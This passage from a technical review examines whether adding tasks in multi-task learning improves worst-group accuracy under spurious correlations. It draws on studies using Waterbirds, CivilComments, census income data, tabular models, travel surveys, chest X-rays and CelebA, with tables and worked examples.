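Joint training with the penalty beats the single-task baseline on all three datasets, by 6.9, 2.1 and 2.1 points, and does slightly better than Just Train Twice on each. It closes about 80 per cent of the gap between the baseline and group DRO on CivilComments, but only 20 to 25 per cent on MultiNLI and Waterbirds, so group labels in training remain far more valuable there.

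The large gain on CivilComments is doubtful. Kulkarni and colleagues took the baseline figures for the two text datasets from a 2022 study by Idrissi and colleagues instead of training the baseline themselves. They did train it on the small version of CivilComments, where it reached 67.4 per cent. That is 6 points better than the baseline figure for the full dataset, which is odd because the small version has only about a twentieth of the data. The two test sets differ, which may explain part of this, but the baseline taken from the earlier study may also be weak. On the small version, joint training with the penalty gains 2.0 points, close to the gains on the other two datasets.

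### How much comes from the added task

The single-task baseline in the main table has neither reconstruction nor the penalty, so the table doesn't separate their effects. A further experiment does so on Waterbirds and the small set of comments. "With labels" means that the model was chosen using group labels on the validation set, and "no labels" means that it was chosen by average accuracy.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, no labels | Waterbirds, with labels | Comments, no labels | Comments, with labels |
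|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 80.1 | 85.4 | 51.6 | 67.4 |
| Penalty only | 82.0 | 86.4 | 51.6 | 66.3 |
| Reconstruction only | 80.1 | 85.3 | 58.3 | 68.5 |
| Reconstruction and penalty | 83.3 | 87.5 | 53.7 | 69.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 82.1 | 85.9 | 52.5 | 68.0 |

The marginal effect of reconstruction depends on whether the penalty is already there:

| Marginal effect of reconstruction (points) | Waterbirds, no labels | Waterbirds, with labels | Comments, no labels | Comments, with labels |
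|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.0 | −0.1 | +6.7 | +1.1 |
| With the penalty | +1.3 | +1.1 | +2.1 | +3.1 |

With the penalty, the effect is positive in all four cases but only 1 to 3 points, and many of the standard deviations between seeds are larger than that. On Waterbirds without group labels, the penalty alone accounts for 1.9 of the 3.2 points by which the full method beats the baseline.

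Without the penalty, reconstruction does nothing on Waterbirds, as the theory predicts. (The two scores of 80.1 also have the same standard deviation, 4.6. Their average accuracies differ, so the runs were not identical, but one entry could be a copying error. The comparison with group labels, 85.4 against 85.3, supports the same conclusion.)

The results on the comments contradict the theory. Without group labels to guide the choice of model, reconstruction alone raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6 to 58.3 per cent, and adding the penalty lowered it to 53.7. If the added task is useful because capacity is limited, the penalty should have increased the gain. The standard deviations are 6.6 and 4.3 points, so the difference may be due to chance, but even then the experiment doesn't support the penalty in this case. With group labels, the penalty helped slightly.

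The best strength for the penalty is also unclear. *Multi-Task Learning with Self-Supervised Objectives can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023), the workshop version, reports that the weakest of the three settings worked best on both datasets and that performance dropped sharply at the strongest. In the simulation, by contrast, the tight limit made the method work. In the journal version, the rank correlation between penalty strength and worst-group accuracy is −0.30 on the comments, which agrees with the workshop version, but +0.41 on Waterbirds, where stronger penalties tended to do better. The accompanying text still recommends low values in general. The strength of the added task hardly mattered, with correlations below 0.1.

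The full method raised average accuracy over the baseline in all four cases, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. This is an advantage over methods that improve accuracy on the worst group but lower it on the others, although Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy by less than a point here.

### Pretraining and other added tasks

Reconstruction needs a network that can already do it reasonably well. Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks that started from random weights.

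| Worst-group accuracy without pretraining (%) | Waterbirds, no labels | Waterbirds, with labels | Comments, no labels | Comments, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 4.5 | 10.1 | 31.1 | 54.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 10.8 | 49.9 | 34.9 | 58.7 |
| Reconstruction and penalty | 1.65 | 12.0 | 31.3 | 56.2 |

On Waterbirds without group labels, the full method lowered worst-group accuracy from 4.5 to 1.65 per cent. These networks averaged only about 65 per cent accuracy, so they had barely learned to tell the birds apart. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how reconstruction affects a working classifier. Just Train Twice was clearly better here, especially with group labels.

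The paper's explanation is that a few thousand images are not enough to learn reconstruction from scratch, and that a task the network cannot solve does not usefully constrain the encoder. A labelled task could fail for the same reason if it has few examples or is very hard.

Pretraining also has a far larger effect than any of the methods. It raised the single-task network's worst-group accuracy from 4.5 to 80.1 per cent on Waterbirds and from 31.1 to 51.6 per cent on the comments. This suggests that the small gains from reconstruction may instead arise because continuing the pretraining task keeps the network from losing useful features while it learns the target. The experiments do not test this explanation separately from the argument about variances.

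Two replacements for the added task provide some evidence about these explanations. On Waterbirds, Kulkarni and colleagues tried SimCLR, which trains the network to recognise whether two altered images come from the same original. With the penalty, SimCLR reached 84.0 per cent without group labels and 87.2 with them, compared with 83.3 and 87.5 for reconstruction. Neither explanation accounts for this success very well, because SimCLR does not reconstruct anything and is not ViT's pretraining task as described in the paper. A more general benefit from the penalty or from extra training on the images may explain part of it.

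For the comments, Kulkarni and colleagues also tried predicting the next word instead of hidden words. Worst-group accuracy fell from 51.6 to 50.9 per cent without group labels and from 67.4 to 67.3 with them. These differences are too small to count as harm, but the task did not help. The two language tasks look very similar and use the same comments, but only predicting hidden words produced a gain. BERT learned to use the words on both sides of a gap, which the researchers suggest makes it poorly suited to predicting text from left to right.

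The hidden-word task helped somewhat more when it used new text than when it used the target's own text. In the workshop version, Kulkarni and colleagues ran the task on an equal number of other comments that had no toxicity labels. Worst-group accuracy reached 57.2 per cent without group labels and 70.5 with them, compared with 53.7 and 69.4 when the task used the training comments. The type of task was the same, so the additional 3.5 and 1.1 points must come from the new comments or from chance. Added labelled datasets usually bring new text too, and a similar comparison would help separate the effect of their text from that of their labels.

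### Whether the core feature has the higher variance

The theory depends on the core feature being the one that contributes more to the reconstruction error, but evidence suggests that the opposite is common in photographs. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) split images into components, ordered them by how much of the variation between pixels they explain, and trained a classifier on only some of them. On TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, training on the strongest components, which explain 90 per cent of the variation, gave 45 per cent accuracy, while training on the weakest, which explain only 20 per cent, gave 55 per cent.

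Balestriero and LeCun's mathematical model is a small shared network with a linear encoder, a head that predicts labels and a head that reconstructs the image. As the weight on reconstruction grows, the encoder moves towards the components with the most variation. This makes a difference unless those components also determine the labels, which they report was never the case in practice. The mismatch was small for images without backgrounds and grew with complicated backgrounds, higher resolution and more classes.

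Both papers find that reconstruction with limited capacity selects high-variance features, but they differ on whether those features are the useful ones. In Waterbirds, the spurious feature is the background, which fills much of the picture, so a tight limit could just as well preserve the background and discard the bill. Balestriero and LeCun measured overall accuracy but not accuracy by group, so this is still a prediction. It would explain why reconstruction without the penalty did not help on Waterbirds and why adding the penalty did not produce a large gain.

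They also prove that in their linear model, adding the same amount of normally distributed noise to every pixel does not change how useful the learned features are for any labelled task. The simulation by Kulkarni and colleagues uses this kind of noise. In the budget example, too, the core feature would come first without any noise, because the order depends on how much each feature varies. Hiding patches, however, can bring reconstruction closer to classification. It did so for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but for a set of handwritten Arabic digits, hiding anything larger than single pixels had the opposite effect.

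A large encoder avoids much of the conflict. Balestriero and LeCun trained one network to reconstruct photographs from ten classes and another that also had a classification head. Adding the labelled task greatly improved classification from the encoder's features and left the reconstruction error unchanged. If the encoder has enough capacity, a labelled task can therefore add useful features without displacing existing ones, although the spurious features also remain.

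Self-supervised training without a labelled task does not reliably avoid shortcuts either. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) tested classifiers built on self-supervised encoders and found that the encoders had learned spurious features. Training the final layer on balanced data was not enough to fix worst-group accuracy, and resampling the examples during self-supervised training did not consistently improve it.

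### Regularisation without an added task

If the penalty accounts for some of the improvement, a developer might not need the second task. In *Elastic Representation*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) penalise the encoder's features in a single-task network. Their method, ElRep, adds the features' nuclear norm and Frobenius norm to the loss. The nuclear norm encourages the network to describe all the examples with few independent directions, and the Frobenius norm keeps it from discarding one of two useful features because they occur together. For example, a network trained with only the nuclear norm concentrated on a bird's head, while one trained with both norms used the head and the wing.

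ElRep raised worst-group accuracy from 70.0 to 79.8 per cent on Waterbirds and from 58.2 to 60.5 per cent on CivilComments. The choice of penalty made little difference on Waterbirds, where ordinary weight decay on the final layer reached 78.9 per cent.

The 10-point gain is much larger than the 1 to 2 points that Kulkarni and colleagues got from the L1 penalty alone. However, Wen and colleagues used ResNet-50, an older image network whose baseline leaves much more room for improvement than ViT's. They also took their baselines from earlier papers. Average accuracy fell from 97.1 to 89.5 per cent, and by a similar amount with weight decay. Some of that change may therefore come from differences in training or in how the papers weight the average.

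ElRep also improved group DRO by 2.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CivilComments. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* has since included the ElRep penalty among its baselines. Any experiment that combines an added task with a penalty therefore needs a single-task baseline with the same penalty.

### The same benchmarks in 2026

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, report results on all three datasets. Their method, MARLA, first trains an ordinary network on 80 per cent of the training data. From the other 20 per cent, it takes the examples where the network assigns low confidence to the right answer and finds the directions in which their encoder features vary most. It then learns a small correction to the head using only those directions, and leaves the encoder unchanged.

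The table compares MARLA with some of the other methods listed in the paper. DPE combines several classifiers, and AFR retrains the final layer with more weight on examples that the first network handled badly. The last row repeats the result from 2024.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Group labels for validation | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | No | 69.1 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
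| Just Train Twice | No | 71.2 | 51.0 | 65.1 |
| DPE | No | 91.0 | 69.9 | 69.3 |
| MARLA | No | 90.1 | 71.6 | 69.7 |
| Target alone | Yes | 69.1 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | 86.7 | 69.3 | 72.6 |
| AFR | Yes | 90.4 | 68.7 | 73.4 |
| MARLA | Yes | 90.7 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| Reconstruction and L1 penalty | Yes | 87.5 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

The results in the Waterbirds column are not directly comparable, because Gourabathina and colleagues used ResNet-50 and Kulkarni and colleagues used ViT. MARLA's 90.7 per cent is 21.6 points above its baseline, while joint training's 87.5 per cent is only 2.1 points above a much stronger baseline.

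For text, both studies used BERT. In the newer study, joint training is 4.7 points behind MARLA on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, the two are level, but AFR is almost 4 points ahead of both. The single-task network also reached 69.5 per cent on MultiNLI in the newer study, compared with the 67.6 that Kulkarni and colleagues used as their baseline. Their 69.7 is only 0.2 points above the newer single-task figure. All the later figures on MultiNLI are well below the 78.0 per cent that group DRO reached with group labels in training.

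Gourabathina and colleagues compare MARLA with 24 other methods, but not with joint training with a reconstruction task. Wen and colleagues also leave it out of their comparison. The 2024 result therefore has not been independently repeated with newer baselines. A test that replaces reconstruction with a labelled task in the same design would be even more useful.

MARLA changes only how the head uses the features, yet on Waterbirds without group labels it raises worst-group accuracy from 69.1 to 90.1 per cent, so the encoder must already have contained most of the information needed to recognise the bird. Wen and colleagues cite several earlier studies concluding that ordinary training learns both core and spurious features, but that the final layer relies too heavily on the spurious ones. An added task acts mainly on the encoder, so on Waterbirds it may be improving the part of the network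 that needs the least help. It has more to offer when the encoder lacks a core feature altogether, a problem that Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge MARLA cannot fix.

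## Income and other tabular data: choosing tasks and raising their number

Kulkarni and colleagues measured performance on the worst group directly, but their added task needed no labels. Li and colleagues also measured it directly, using labelled added tasks drawn from US census records. The network uses ten features of each person, including age, sex and education, to predict whether their income is above $50,000. The paper counts 51 states (one must be a territory or district) and treats each as a task. One state is the target, and the other fifty are candidates to add.

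Here, an added task is the same prediction for people in another state. Each person has only one label, so the problem with the two-digit images, where one label revealed part of the other, cannot arise in the same form. States differ in their populations and in how features such as education relate to income. If adding a state helps, it may be only because the encoder trains on more people.

Li and colleagues divide each state's population into nine racial groups and report the lowest accuracy of any group. These groups are defined by race alone, whereas those in Waterbirds combine an attribute with a label. If 90 per cent of a racial group earn less than $50,000, a network that always answers "below" is 90 per cent accurate for that group but misses every high earner in it. The lowest accuracy may instead fall on a group whose incomes are split evenly around $50,000 and are therefore harder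 to predict. The paper also does not identify a spurious feature, so a low score need not mean that the network relied on a shortcut.

### One added state at a time

Li and colleagues chose four target states, trained each with every one of the other fifty states in turn, and compared the target's accuracy with its single-task baseline. For all four targets, some added states raised accuracy and others lowered it. This negative transfer occurred even though the tasks share the same features and label definition.

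This comparison uses accuracy over everyone in the target state's test data, not worst-group accuracy.

The results for single states also don't show which combination is best. Tu and colleagues had three added datasets for each target and could leave out one at a time, but fifty candidates form more than 10¹⁵ sets, too many to test them all.

### A score for each state

Li and colleagues estimate the effect of each state from a sample of these sets. For one target, the method has five steps:

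1. Draw a random set S of candidate states, for example five of the fifty.
2. Train a shared network on the target and these states, and measure its loss f(S) on validation data from the target.
3. Repeat this for several hundred random sets of the same size.
4. Give each state i a score θᵢ, and choose the scores so that the sum g(S) = Σ θᵢ over the states in S comes as close as possible to f(S), as measured by the average squared error.
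5. Keep the states whose scores are below a threshold, and train the final network on the target and those states.

A lower score is better because f is a loss. The version that worked best was the negative margin, where the margin is the probability the network gives to the right answer minus the highest probability it gives to a wrong one. A loss of −0.54 means the right answer leads by 0.54 on average.

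Here is an invented case with three candidates, A, B and C, and sets of two:

| Added states | Loss, everyone | Loss, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.54 | −0.20 |
| A and C | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| B and C | −0.40 | −0.26 |

For the column that covers everyone, the scores must satisfy θ(A) + θ(B) = −0.54, θ(A) + θ(C) = −0.46 and θ(B) + θ(C) = −0.40. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the last gives 2θ(A) = −0.60, so θ(A) is −0.30. Similarly, θ(B) is −0.24 and θ(C) is −0.16. A threshold of −0.2 keeps A and B and drops C.

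The scores in the other column are −0.14 for A, −0.06 for B and −0.20 for C. The worst group does best with A and C, so B is now the state to drop. Li and colleagues define f as an average over the target's whole validation set and give no separate formula for the worst group. The scores therefore rank states by their effect on everyone, and the selection helps the worst group only as far as that ranking agrees with the worst group's own.

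The linear model has no constant term, so each score includes a share of the performance that the target would reach anyway, and a state can have a negative score without helping. If the target alone has a loss of −0.48, only A and B together improve on it, although all three scores are negative. The three scores add up to −0.70, which would make the full set look better than any pair, but sums are comparable only between sets of the same size. The missing constant term is one reason to choose the threshold on validation data. Li and colleagues try values from −0.5 to 0.5.

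A score does capture the effect of swapping one state for another. The scores of A and B differ by 0.06, which is also the difference in loss between "A and C" and "B and C". With fifty candidates, the method averages this difference over many random sets of other states. The marginal effect Δ(j | S) depends on the set S, so the score is a kind of average marginal effect and can be wrong for the set the developer uses.

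### Cost and accuracy of the predictions

Li and colleagues prove that the number of random sets needed grows only slightly faster than the number of candidates. In their experiments, eight trained models per candidate were enough, or up to 400 models for each target state. Trying all pairs of states would take 1,225 models. The longest case took 145 hours on one graphics processor. Fewer models give a similar ranking. For two target states, 200 random sets identified nine of the ten best states found with 400 sets, and 100 sets identified seven.

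Using 40 per cent of the data and stopping after 20 per cent of the usual training time can reduce the total time further. On two text datasets, this cut the total from 38 hours to 3 and from 31 hours to 4, while the final results fell by less than half a point.

Li and colleagues tested the scores by using them to predict whether new sets of states would help or harm the target. For the four states in the earlier comparison, the predictions had an average F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the method finds, and here it is calculated for whichever outcome is rarer, help or harm. If both shares are 80 per cent, F1 is 0.8. If 30 per cent of the sets were harmful, predicting harm for every set would score only 0.46. The predictions are useful, but some are wrong, so a developer should still train a model on the chosen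 set and check it.

They also concern the target's overall performance, and evidence on other measures suggests that worst-group accuracy would be harder to predict. For Hawaii and Louisiana, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.86 when f was the margin, 0.61 when it was the usual cross-entropy loss and 0.34 when it was plain accuracy. Accuracy changes only when a prediction changes from right to wrong or wrong to right, so a sum of scores approximates it poorly. Worst-group accuracy has the same problem, is measured on fewer people, and can change which group it refers to.

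### Results for the worst group

The comparison covers six target states. It includes two single-task methods designed to protect small groups: group DRO and Correct-n-Contrast, which uses contrastive learning to counter spurious correlations. HOA is the older method, which averages results for pairs of tasks. The row "best one or two states" comes from a search through all single states and pairs. The last column gives the unweighted mean over the six states.

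| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Hawaii | Kansas | Louisiana | New Jersey | Nevada | South Carolina | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 74.56 | 75.50 | 74.90 | 76.95 | 73.06 | 75.56 | 75.09 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 74.37 | 75.52 | 74.25 | 77.60 | 73.22 | 76.23 | 75.20 |
| All fifty states | 73.63 | 75.22 | 73.24 | 77.28 | 73.22 | 76.23 | 74.80 |
| States selected by HOA | 74.67 | 75.22 | 73.69 | 77.49 | 73.88 | 76.80 | 75.29 |
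| Best one or two states | 75.10 | 77.03 | 73.60 | 77.40 | 73.21 | 77.16 | 75.58 |
| States selected by linear scores | 75.47 | 76.96 | 75.62 | 78.17 | 75.21 | 77.62 | 76.51 |

Selection by linear scores usually keeps three or four of the fifty states. Adding the remaining 46 or so lowered worst-group accuracy for all six targets, by 0.9 to 2.4 points and by 1.7 on average. This is the most direct evidence so far that adding labelled tasks can reduce accuracy on the worst group, although it shows the effect of a block of tasks and not of any single one.

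Li and colleagues report an average gain of 1.17 points over single-task methods, which matches a comparison with the better of group DRO and Correct-n-Contrast in each state. They also report that their selection consistently beats the best one or two states, by 1.21 points. However, their table gives an average gain of 0.93 points, and in Kansas the best one or two states do slightly better.

An earlier workshop version, *Task Modeling*, reports an average gain of 1.03 per cent in worst-group accuracy on six targets. Its abstract also gives a gain of 0.57 per cent in average performance, so the worst group seems to have gained more than the population as a whole. The abstract describes the baseline only as "prior methods", not explicitly as single-task training, so these gains do not measure the effect of adding tasks. In the journal version, the average gain over the best earlier method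 in each state is 0.84 points.

The main gap in the journal version's comparison is the lack of a plain single-task network. Without that baseline, the results don't show whether adding all fifty states harmed the worst group relative to training on the target alone, or whether adding only the selected states helped it. Training with the selected states beat group DRO, which suggests that they helped, but group DRO does not improve on ordinary training in every setting.

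An appendix does include the plain single-task network, for two measures of the gap between Black and white people. Adding all fifty states reduced the first, the difference in how often the network recognises people who earn more than $50,000, from 17.8 to 14.2 points on average. This gap shrank in four states, most in South Carolina (from 29.9 to 21.2) and Louisiana (from 29.6 to 21.3), and grew slightly in Kansas and New Jersey. The second, the difference in how often the network predicts a high income for people whatever their actual income, fell from 17.4 points to 15.6 with all fifty states and to 13.3 with the selected ones. Added tasks can evidently benefit a disadvantaged group here, but a gap can also narrow because the network does worse for the group that was ahead, so these figures cannot replace worst-group accuracy.

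### How much the small groups can tell

The smallest racial group has between 52 and 75 people in five of the states and 203 in South Carolina. If the worst group is about that small, correcting the prediction for one person raises its accuracy by 1.3 to 1.9 points in each of the five states, as much as the average gain from selection. The paper does not specify whether the counts cover the whole dataset or part of it. If they cover the whole dataset, the test set for each of these five states would contain only 10 to 15 people from the smallest group.

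The paper's standard deviations, mostly below 1 point, do not cover this uncertainty, because they measure variation between training runs and not variation from having different people in the test set. However, all the methods were tested on the same data, which removes some of the noise from the comparison, and the worst group may be one of the larger ones, which would make the uncertainty smaller. Selection also beat using all fifty states in all six comparisons, which would happen about once in 64 tries if the two were equally good. The evidence that selection helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

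### Why fifty states might be too many

The simplest explanation is that the added states dilute the target's data. Li and colleagues pool the training data, which weights each task by its number of records. Hawaii has 4,638 training records, and the six targets average about 13,000. If the other states also average about 13,000, Hawaii contributes about 8 per cent of the loss when four states are added and about 0.7 per cent when all fifty are, so the encoder then learns almost entirely from other states. Giving the target a higher weight might reduce the harm without removing any tasks.

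The encoder's capacity may also matter. For the census data, it is one layer with 32 features, shared by up to 51 heads. A wider layer could hold features for more states, but the reported experiments do not vary the width.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on choosing the right states. Scores based on plain accuracy were much less reliable in the test on Hawaii and Louisiana, but states chosen with them still gave an average worst-group accuracy of 75.96 per cent, compared with 76.51 for the better scores and 74.80 for all fifty states. That is about two-thirds of the gain, and a good part of it may come simply from using fewer states. A control with a few randomly chosen states would settle this. The method already trains hundreds of such models, so their average worst-group accuracy could have been reported as the control.

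Sometimes it is better to keep most of the tasks. Li and colleagues applied the same method to datasets in which many rough rules label the same texts. On one of them, the method kept 160 of 164 rules. Accuracy was 93.5 per cent with those 160 and 89.0 per cent with all 164, so a few very noisy tasks may have caused most of the loss. With 24 candidate language datasets, the method kept only three or four, as it did with the states. Compared with training on the target alone, adding all 24 datasets lowered the result on two of five targets and raised it on the other three. Li and colleagues did not measure subgroup accuracy in any of these text experiments.

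### What an additive score misses

Summing scores treats each state's effect as the same whatever other states are included. That effect can vary even in the simple model that Li and colleagues use for their theory. In that model, each task has its own coefficients, a single shared set is fitted to all the tasks, and the loss depends on how far the shared set is from the target task's coefficients.

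Suppose one coefficient describes the effect of education on income. It is 1.0 in the target state, 1.4 in state D and 0.6 in state E, and the three states have equally many records. Training on the target and D gives a shared coefficient of 1.2, which has a squared error of 0.04 for the target state. Training on the target and E gives 0.8, with the same error. An additive model fitted to these two results would predict an error of 0.08 when both D and E are added. But the average of all three coefficients is 1.0, so the actual error is zero.

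Li and colleagues prove that, given enough data and enough trained models, a threshold on the scores separates tasks close to the target from those further away. In their one-dimensional example, all the added tasks lie on the same side of the target, so this kind of cancellation cannot occur.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. Two neighbouring states may both supply people of a kind that the target lacks. Either would help, but the second adds little after the first. The method keeps both because each has a good score. It may then leave out a state with a slightly worse score that might have supplied something new.

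The obvious remedy is to score every pair of tasks as well as each task individually. With fifty candidates, this adds 1,225 scores, far more than 400 trained models can determine. Li and colleagues mention this extension but reject it for large numbers of tasks because the number of models required grows with the square of the number of candidates. Their results suggest that summing the individual scores is good enough for overall performance. This has not been tested for the worst group, where taking the minimum over groups introduces a further interaction between tasks.

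### More labels for the same rows

Adding a column of labels to an existing table adds no people, so a gain cannot come from extra people as it can when states are added. The shared network must also predict more labels from the same features.

In *TabPFN-MT*, Cureton and Armanfard (2026) examined how performance changes with the number of such labels. Their model is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trained on 3.3 million synthetic tables. Given a new table with some rows labelled, it predicts the labels of the others without further training. It can predict up to five labels at once, while earlier models of this kind predicted one at a time. A single output layer produces all the predictions, so the model is not quite a shared network in the usual sense, which would have a separate head for each task.

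One experiment increased the number of targets and varied the correlation between them from 0.2 to 0.8. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The multi-task model's advantage over single-task prediction shrank gradually as the number of targets rose, most steeply at a correlation of 0.2.

Cureton and Armanfard attribute this to limited capacity. Their fixed-size model must divide its capacity among the targets, while the baseline gets a new network for each one. They suspect a bottleneck in the output layer, which is plausible because tasks with little in common need more separate features. However, when they compared nine versions of the model, one with the narrowest internal representation did best overall, even though wider versions should have eased a bottleneck. The wider versions may have helped with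 five targets and hurt elsewhere, but the comparison combines all the datasets, so it cannot show whether this happened.

The paper defines the multi-task gain relative to an ordinary single-task network that was not pretrained on synthetic tables, so the gain includes the benefit of pretraining. The decline in the gain is more informative than its size, because the pretrained model is the same throughout.

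High correlation between labels appears to help in this experiment, whereas it caused the harm with the two-digit images. Average performance can benefit as long as the correlation holds in new rows, and the minority of rows where it fails barely affect the AUC. A developer who reads the result as advice to add strongly correlated labels could therefore harm the worst group without noticing.

The same pattern appeared in pretraining. Cureton and Armanfard tried synthetic tables in which a separate causal model generated each label, so the tasks were largely unrelated. Performance was better when a single, more complicated model generated all the labels, and they report that using many independent models led to negative transfer.

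### Rare classes

None of these results is broken down by group. The closest to a subgroup measure is the macro-averaged F1 score, which weights rare and common classes equally. Cureton and Armanfard report that their model sometimes scores lower than the best single-task models on this measure, and they suggest that a model trained on one target captures rare classes more precisely.

Their results for ordinary networks look like support for this idea. The study compares separate single-task networks with a joint network on 61 datasets with one target and 283 with several:

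| | AUC, one target | Accuracy, one target | F1, one target | AUC, several | Accuracy, several | F1, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task networks | 0.786 | 0.765 | 0.658 | 0.677 | 0.536 | 0.398 |
| Joint network | 0.790 | 0.741 | 0.545 | 0.683 | 0.518 | 0.344 |

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of joint training on rare classes, because the two models must also differ in some other way. The joint network's F1 score is 11 points lower on datasets with only one target, where it has nothing to share. On the datasets with several targets, its AUC is slightly higher but its F1 score is more than 5 points lower. Sharing may contribute to that gap by harming rare classes, but so may another difference between the models, such as their design or tuning.

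AUC is a better basis for comparison, because the two networks are nearly equal on it when there is one target. On datasets that came with several labels, the joint network scored 0.755 and the single-task networks 0.763. On datasets in which the researchers had turned input columns into targets, both scored 0.677. The joint network scored higher, 0.700 to 0.652, on samples from two large collections, one of shopping data and the other built from the same census source that Li and colleagues used, this time with two labels for each person. So joint training can raise or lower even average performance. Cureton and Armanfard do not report accuracy by race or any other group on the census data, although that would have allowed a comparison between adding people and adding labels.

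### When training data are scarce

If an added label helps by providing information that the target's own labels lack, it should help most when the target has few labels. Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, using household travel surveys from the Seattle region. They predicted age, gender, household income and the number of children in the household from people's travel patterns, such as the timing of trips and the share made by car. They compared one shared network with four heads, one for each prediction, to a baseline of four separate networks.

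With all the training data, the two approaches had similar accuracy and AUC. As the training set shrank to 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent, the shared network did modestly better on age, gender and number of children, but the results for income were mixed, particularly with the least data. Uğurel and colleagues interpret the income results as a sign that sharing can obscure distinctions that matter for one task.

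In another test, they trained on surveys from 2017 and 2019 and predicted the labels in the 2023 survey, after the pandemic had changed how people travel. This time income and the number of children were among the clearest gains, age gained less, and gender showed little benefit or slight harm. The order of the tasks by benefit changed almost completely between the two tests, so the relation between these four labels cannot by itself determine which task benefits. The shared network's probabilities were also generally more trustworthy, with less confidence in wrong answers, even where its accuracy was no better.

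The results for the smallest training sets deserve little weight. The three surveys cover roughly 15,000 people after cleaning, so 0.1 per cent of the training data is about ten people, which is very few when age alone has six categories.

The shared and single-task networks also differ in size. Uğurel and colleagues gave the shared network layers of 256 and 128 units and each single-task network layers of 64 and 32, so four single-task networks together are as wide as the shared one. But the number of connections between two layers is the product of their widths, so the shared network has 32,768 connections between these layers, while the four single-task networks have 8,192 in total. Each task in the shared network can also use all 256 units instead of 64. Some of the shared network's advantage may therefore come from its size. In Cureton and Armanfard's test, the size difference favoured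 the baseline, which grew with every task while the joint model stayed the same size. The same added label could look helpful in one study and harmful in the other, depending on how researchers match the sizes.

Uğurel and colleagues suggest that sharing is especially useful when some targets have few informative examples, as with rare subgroups. Their comparison does not test this, because it reports each measure for a whole task. The small subgroups in their data would also be difficult to assess. People aged 75 or over make up 3 to 5 per cent of each survey, and only 161 respondents across all three describe themselves as non-binary. If a random fifth of the data were held out for testing, it would include about 32 of these 161, and the prediction for a single person would change the group's accuracy by about 3 points.

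## Faces and chest X-rays: adding labels to the same images

The most direct way to add a task is to give each training image another label, which adds no new examples. A radiologist who has marked an X-ray for a collapsed lung can also mark it for an enlarged heart, and an annotator who has recorded hair colour can also record glasses or a beard.

### Chest drains

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. Many X-rays of the condition therefore show a tube, and a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. *ShortKit-ML*, which describes a toolkit for detecting such shortcuts in medical images, lists chest drains as a known example. The worst subgroup is then likely to be patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain, some of whom are still waiting for treatment.

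If sharing favours features useful for several tasks, adding labels should help here. A chest drain is a useful cue only for pneumothorax, so the encoder should drop it if the network also has to find other conditions. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it depends on what the other tasks are.

In the invented example below, a feature's benefit is how much it lowers a task's loss, and the encoder responds to the average benefit over the tasks. When pneumothorax is the only task, the chest drain has a benefit of 3 and the visible edge of the collapsed lung has a benefit of 2.

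| Added task | Benefit of lung edge to added task | Benefit of drain to added task | Average, lung edge | Average, drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2 | 3 |
| Is one lung smaller than the other? | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Is the heart enlarged? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Is there fluid around the lung? | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

When the added task is comparing the size of the lungs, the lung edge overtakes the drain, as the argument predicts. The drain is useless for the heart task too, but that task doesn't need the lung edge, so the drain keeps the same relative lead. If the encoder had room for only two features, the outline of the heart could displace the lung edge, which is now the weakest of the three. The added task must therefore need the target's core feature, as well as having no use for the shortcut.

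Fluid around the lung is a bad choice of label to add to collapsed lung. Doctors treat both conditions with chest drains, so both tasks can use the drain as a shortcut, and its advantage over the lung edge as a cue doubles from 1.5 times to 3 times.

All of this assumes that features compete for space, as they did in Kulkarni and colleagues' simulation with a tight limit.

### Blond hair and gender

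Researchers who study shortcuts in photographs often use CelebA, which has about 202,500 pictures with 40 yes-or-no labels each. The usual target is blond hair and the usual shortcut is gender. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that the training set is 44 per cent non-blond women, 41 per cent non-blond men, 14 per cent blond women and 1 per cent blond men.

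*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) counts 182 blond men among 19,867 validation images. About 25 per cent of the women are blond, compared with only 2 per cent of the men. A network that classified every man as non-blond would score zero on blond men, but those errors would affect only 0.9 per cent of all the images. Ordinary training produces a less extreme gap between average and worst-group accuracy. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a single-task baseline with 94.8 per cent average accuracy and 41.1 per cent in the worst group.

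Some of those errors may be the annotators' mistakes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that CelebA's labels are inconsistent and partly inaccurate. This matters most for small groups. If annotators had wrongly marked 1% of non-blond men as blond, more than 80 of the 182 "blond men" would be mislabelled.

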